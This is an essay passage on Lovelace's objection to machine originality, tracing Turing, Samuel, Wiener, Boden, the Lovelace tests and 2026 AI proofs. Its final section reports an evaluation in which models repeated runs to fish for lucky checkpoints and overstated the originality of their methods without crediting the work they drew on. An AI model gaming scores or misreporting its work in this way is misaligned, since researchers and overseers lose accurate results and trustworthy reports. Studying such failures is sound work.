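Turing returned to Lovelace in the last part of the paper, after admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He wrote that one could say a person injects an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He then compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The neutron causes a disturbance that dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in one above a critical size.

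In the same way, an idea presented to most human minds produces less than one idea in reply, on average, but a few minds will turn it into a whole theory. If each idea prompts half an idea, a new one leads to only one more in total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on). If each prompts 1.1 ideas, the total grows without limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" too. This is a good way to ask about new methods and ideas, but it doesn't answer the question. Turing himself described the passage as "recitations tending to produce belief".

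Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program for the imitation game, even if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, comparable to the mind of a child, and educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, but hoped it would be faster than natural selection because the experimenter could trace the cause of a weakness and look for a change to correct it.

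Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it had done shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. Turing noted that rewards and punishments defined this way do not require the machine to have feelings. The method is slow, though, because each signal can convey little more than a yes or a no. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore also needs a way to give orders in some symbolic language.

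Turing sketched how such orders might work in a machine with built-in logic. The machine stores the facts that the teacher has said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it infers the order, and it is built so that it then starts the homework. The most important orders would concern reasoning. Many steps are permitted at any point in a proof, and choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The teacher might supply some rules for choosing, such as not using a slower method when another has proved quicker, and the machine might produce others by generalising from experience.

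Turing comes closest here to a machine that originates a new method. If the machine infers a rule about how to look for proofs, nobody supplied that rule, although somebody supplied the means of inferring it. Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine's rules can change even though they describe it completely. The basic rules stay fixed, while learning alters rules of a "less pretentious kind", and he suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel.

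Turing also thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, since learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It does not help his case much, because the only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try, while drawing at random from the 149 numbers in the range, with repeats allowed, takes 149 tries on average. Turing's case for randomness depends on searches with many solutions, where counting in order may first mean going through a very long stretch that contains none. He believed that learning was a search of this sort.

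Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, and this is the point that bears most directly on Lovelace's objection. In ordinary computing, people try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. With a learning machine, they may know how to train it without knowing how it does what it has learned, so Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform" no longer sets a useful limit.

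Turing knew that ignorance alone was not enough. He remarked that most programs would make a computer do something nobody could make sense of. Intelligent behaviour had to depart from the strict discipline of computation, but only slightly. In a lecture from about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing also warned that somebody could arrange a machine's experiences so that it built itself into a form they had planned all along, which he called "a gross form of cheating". A learning machine has therefore originated a method only if its lessons did not already contain the method.

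In 1950 there was hardly any evidence that learning machines would work. Turing reported that he had taught one child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success. Jack Copeland, who introduced the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this was probably the machine from Turing's 1948 report, a design that existed only on paper. The section on learning describes how a machine might develop methods of its own, but Turing did not yet have an example of one that had done so.

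### The BBC talk of May 1951

In May 1951 the BBC broadcast a series of talks on computers, and three speakers in a row discussed Lovelace's sentence. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, compares them from the surviving transcripts. Hartree, who spoke first, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", even when it modifies them. He also quoted Lovelace but inserted the word "only", so that her sentence described nothing but a limit. Three days later the mathematician Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, said that her dictum "needs to be received with some reserve". He explained that it was not difficult to write a program of moderate length whose course even its author could not predict.

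Turing gave his clearest answer to Lovelace in his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a week after Newman's. He agreed with her view "as far as it goes". People planned a calculation in advance, like a military operation, and they preferred to have as little doubt as possible about what would happen. He said that a computer used in this way could fairly be described as not originating anything. But he argued that this depended on how people used computers, and that they could use them differently.

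He then turned to the word "only", which Lovelace had not written, though he thought the rest of her passage made it tempting to read the word in. Turing accepted that a machine can only do what we order it to do, and that anything else is a mechanical fault. But it does not follow, he argued, that it can only do what we *know how* to order, because we may give an order without knowing what it will lead to. Similarly, a person can plant a seed without understanding germination, and the plant still comes up. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing would be inclined to say that the machine "had originated something", rather than that the behaviour was implicit in the program and all the originality was ours.

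This improves on the argument from surprise in two ways. The result now has to be interesting as well as unexpected, which excludes the voltage example. It also has to be unexpected to the people who programmed the machine, so a trick that its maker understands no longer counts. Turing rejected "implicit in the program" for the reason he had given in 1950, that nobody knows all the consequences of what they know.

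The comparison with a seed is less convincing. Programmers write the program, whereas a gardener does not design the seed, so a critic can still credit the programmers with whatever the program produces. The comparison suits a learning machine better, since much of what such a machine does depends on its experience. The test is also rather easy to pass. Even Babbage could not predict the more distant changes of law in his counting engine. If those changes were interesting, Turing's words would apply to them, although Babbage had supplied the entire mechanism. An interesting and unforeseen outcome may therefore be a new result or a new method, and one has to look at what the programmers put in to tell which.

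Turing said much less about machines with purposes of their own. In the BBC talk he said that a machine imitating a brain must appear to have free will, and he suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. That would make the machine hard to predict, but it would not give it aims. In the 1950 paper he expected machines to modify their own programs soon "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". That machine already has its purpose before it starts to improve, and the child machine gets its purpose from the teacher, who decides what to reward.

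## The objection in debates on machine creativity since Turing

In 1950 Turing had no successful learning machine to show his critics. By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program that needed only eight to ten hours of play to become better than he was. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as the balance of pieces. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. When looking ahead gave a position a different score from the one first assigned, the program adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. It also replaced rarely helpful features with others from the list.

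The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), discussed this program in *Science* in May 1960. He rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. Machines, he wrote, "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". This worried him because machines act faster than people can follow and may do damage before anyone understands what they are doing. He concluded that people had to be sure the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted.

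Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. He repeated the view Wiener had rejected, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", with an exception for malfunctions. Any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel allowed that programs might one day rewrite those rules, or design better machines, but only after somebody had told them how to proceed. He thought that anyone who expected a machine to develop a will of its own had to believe either in magic or that human beings are just as mechanical. (Turing had taken the second option in 1951.)

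Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about purposes than the word "refutation" suggests, since Wiener also assumed that people put the purpose in. They disagreed about methods, and on that question Samuel's own program is evidence against him. Nobody had put in its final weights, which came from playing. Samuel could reply that he had put in the procedure for finding them, but then "put in" covers everything that follows from what the programmer wrote, and the claim no longer excludes anything. The program did have a limit. It could work out how much weight to give each feature of a checkers position, but Samuel had supplied the features. In 1959 he had written that it ought to generate its own, and that nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so.

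### Boden's four questions

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), divided the dispute into four "Lovelace questions". The first is whether ideas from computing can help explain human creativity. The second is whether computers could ever do things that at least appear creative, and the third is whether they could appear to recognise creativity, for instance in a human's poem. The fourth is whether a computer could really be creative, so that the credit would not belong entirely to the programmer.

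Boden answered yes to the first three questions, which she regarded as scientific. She thought that the fourth, which no experiment could settle, was partly a philosophical puzzle about meaning and partly a moral decision about whether to give computers a kind of respect that people now give only to one another.

Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and described three ways of reaching either kind: combining familiar ideas, exploring what a set of rules allows, and changing the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. A machine that composed pieces within given laws of harmony, as Lovelace imagined, would be exploring. Schoenberg changed the rules when he gave up writing in a key.

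Separating real from apparent creativity clarifies what people disagree about, but it also makes one position impossible to test. Someone who accepts that a machine has found a theorem by a method nobody gave it, but still denies that the machine is really creative, makes no prediction about what machines will do. Lovelace's claim that the engine could not anticipate mathematical truths does predict something about the machine's output, so evidence can at least partly test it.

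### The Lovelace Test and its replacement

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn the fourth question into a test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out the three conditions of their test. The machine must produce some output, it must do so by processes it can repeat, which rules out a hardware fault, and its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how it did it.

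Critics object that no machine could pass the Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could also, given enough time, explain what it did. They argue that this also applies to a machine that learns, because its designer can work out what data would have led to the output.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation. The engineers who run a modern language model can replay every multiplication behind a sentence it produced, and if that counts, no digital computer will ever pass. If the explanation has to give reasons that a person can follow, many models already pass, but so might a scrambled program that prints the same gibberish every time, since the three conditions do not require the output to be any good. The test also measures the designer's knowledge as much as the machine's ability. If researchers learned to understand how a network works, the network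 would go from passing to failing without changing.

Riedl's replacement test gives the machine's designer no role. A human judge chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets requirements in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a love story with an alien kidnapping, a heroine who rescues the world, and a cat that can talk and helps her do it. The machine passes if the judge agrees that the result is a story and meets every requirement. A referee can veto requirements that would be unrealistic for an average person. To compare machines, each judge starts with one requirement and adds another in every round until the machine fails. A machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across all judges, so one that passes four, six and eleven rounds with three judges scores seven.

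Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass the Lovelace 2.0 test. Language models now routinely write stories of the kind it asks for. The standard is deliberately low, since the work only has to be as good as an unskilled person's and its beauty does not count. The test rewards a machine for following orders, but the judge supplies only the purpose and a description of the finished story, whereas the users Lovelace described had to know the operations for producing a result. The test therefore checks for new results and leaves open where the machine got its way of writing stories.

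### Models that learn from human work

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually until the network is good at predicting text. Engineers write the training procedure but don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, which is close to what Turing hoped for from his child machine. (A 2024 survey mistakenly credits Turing with the view he was rebutting.) Crediting the programmers with every idea in the output is no longer plausible, so critics now tend to credit the people who wrote the training text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together pieces of language by probability, without regard to meaning.

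A machine that recombines existing ideas may still originate something. Boden counted combining familiar ideas as one way of being creative, and every new proof uses old mathematics. The objection holds only if the model adds nothing important to what it combines. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Those ideas already existed, but experts had worked on the problem for eighty years without making the connection. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

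The other main argument against machine creativity is about intentions. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over paints in a studio, and the spill makes a beautiful and original picture. Gaut argues that this person has not been creative, because the picture was luck. Others add that calling people creative praises them, and that praise makes sense only for those responsible for what they do. If creativity requires consciously aiming at a goal, and language models have no conscious goals, they cannot be creative however good their output is.

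Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, accept that current AI has no such intentions but deny that creativity requires them. They propose that creativity is an ability, and that calling something creative means inferring that its internal organisation enables it to produce new, valuable and surprising things, including in other circumstances. This excludes the spilled paint, since somebody who knocks over a second set will probably just make a mess. Intentions still count as evidence that a person has the ability, but other evidence can be enough.

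Pearson and colleagues base part of their case on how people talk. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in books and found a steep rise from about 2017, with a recent rise in news articles as well. They admit that some of these writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The counts also stop in 2022, before most people had used a language model, and common usage can be wrong. The argument from ability is better because it explains, without assuming anything about consciousness, why the accident does not count. But it doesn't settle who should get the credit. A model may have the ability only because of the people whose work it learned from, and judging how much the model added requires looking at particular results.

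### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI systems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle in which every clue links two unknowns, so that knowing one gives the other, as in x − y = 3. If all the clues are consistent, the puzzle is easy to solve by guessing one value and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that when the clues conflict, it is, roughly, NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method) to tell puzzles in which some answer satisfies nearly all the clues from puzzles in which every answer fails nearly all of them.

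Proofs in this area often encode each value as a long string of bits, usually with a scheme called the long code. They then use a noise test to catch strings that are not proper encodings, by comparing positions in the string that differ by small random changes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, texted her first reactions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), who printed them in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which was neither the long code nor the later short code but "some alien craziness".

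This is strong evidence of a new method, because Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well and was critical of the paper. She complained that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. She also still suspected that a more natural proof existed. But she wrote her messages on the evening of the release, when, as Aaronson noted, people had understood almost none of the proofs. A formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, shows that the argument is correct but does not show whether its ideas are new.

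Other results contradict what experts had believed. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians had been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s, and many were confident that it could come down to 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's system reached 9/4 in October, by an approach completely different from earlier ones, and proved in November that no method can do better. Quanta Magazine describes another case, in which AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have given the wrong answer both times.

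A new result does not always need a new method. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used an approach called forcing. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed that approach, according to Scientific American. By Turing's rule about teachers and pupils, the machine gets credit for the proof but not for the approach.

The Riemann hypothesis is a mixed case. It implies that a simple estimate of the number of primes up to n is never off by much more than √n. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130, while the square root of a million is 1,000. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified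 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He says he chose the general approach, which was to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting in which to try them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

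His main example concerns an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis by counting points. A nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 can vanish ten times over at no more than 100 points, because it cannot have more zeros than its degree. This repeated vanishing at a point is called multiplicity, and mathematicians detect it by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

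So Claude supplied at least one important idea, and Alpöge reports tens of similar moments, but he supplied the plan. His is the only first-hand account, and he works for the company that makes the model, but by crediting Claude he gave away credit for solving the most famous problem in his field. The proof is good evidence that a machine can contribute new methods, but weaker evidence of what Claude could have done without him. Separating their contributions more exactly may take some time. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (the title is ironic), expects people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, while Alpöge thinks major simplifications may come almost immediately.

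The problems these machines worked on all came from people. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that two classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed, and thanked another mathematician for suggesting the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

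The nearest thing to an exception came in August, when Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a different new result as an "unintended byproduct". Claude then offered to write it up as a paper. Nobody had asked for that result, but somebody had asked for the work that led to it, and AI assistants ordinarily offer a next step, so the episode is only a faint hint that Claude had a purpose of its own.

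### A method the models did not find

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether models can invent a method. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for a new way of training AI systems. The benchmark was a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on.

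Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, or 35% on a more generous assessment. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement, according to Owen's (2026) full report. Both write-ups overstated the methods' originality and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

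This is evidence against models inventing new methods, and it is stronger because the researchers knew what the models had and had not seen. But it covers only one task, and inventing a method was not the only difficulty. Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data also failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy that it did not acknowledge, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. A failure on this task therefore doesn't show that the model lacked a good idea.

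Fable 5 was also the model that Alpöge had used on the Jacobian conjecture. The difference may lie in how quickly an idea can be tested in each kind of work. Algebra can confirm a counterexample, whereas a new training method needs long experiments whose scores vary by chance. Both models exploited that variation by repeating nearly identical runs, which made useless methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The models did not need a purpose of their own in either case. The researchers wanted a better method but gave the models a score to improve. Wiener had warned in 1960 about this kind of gap between the purpose people want and the one they put into a machine.
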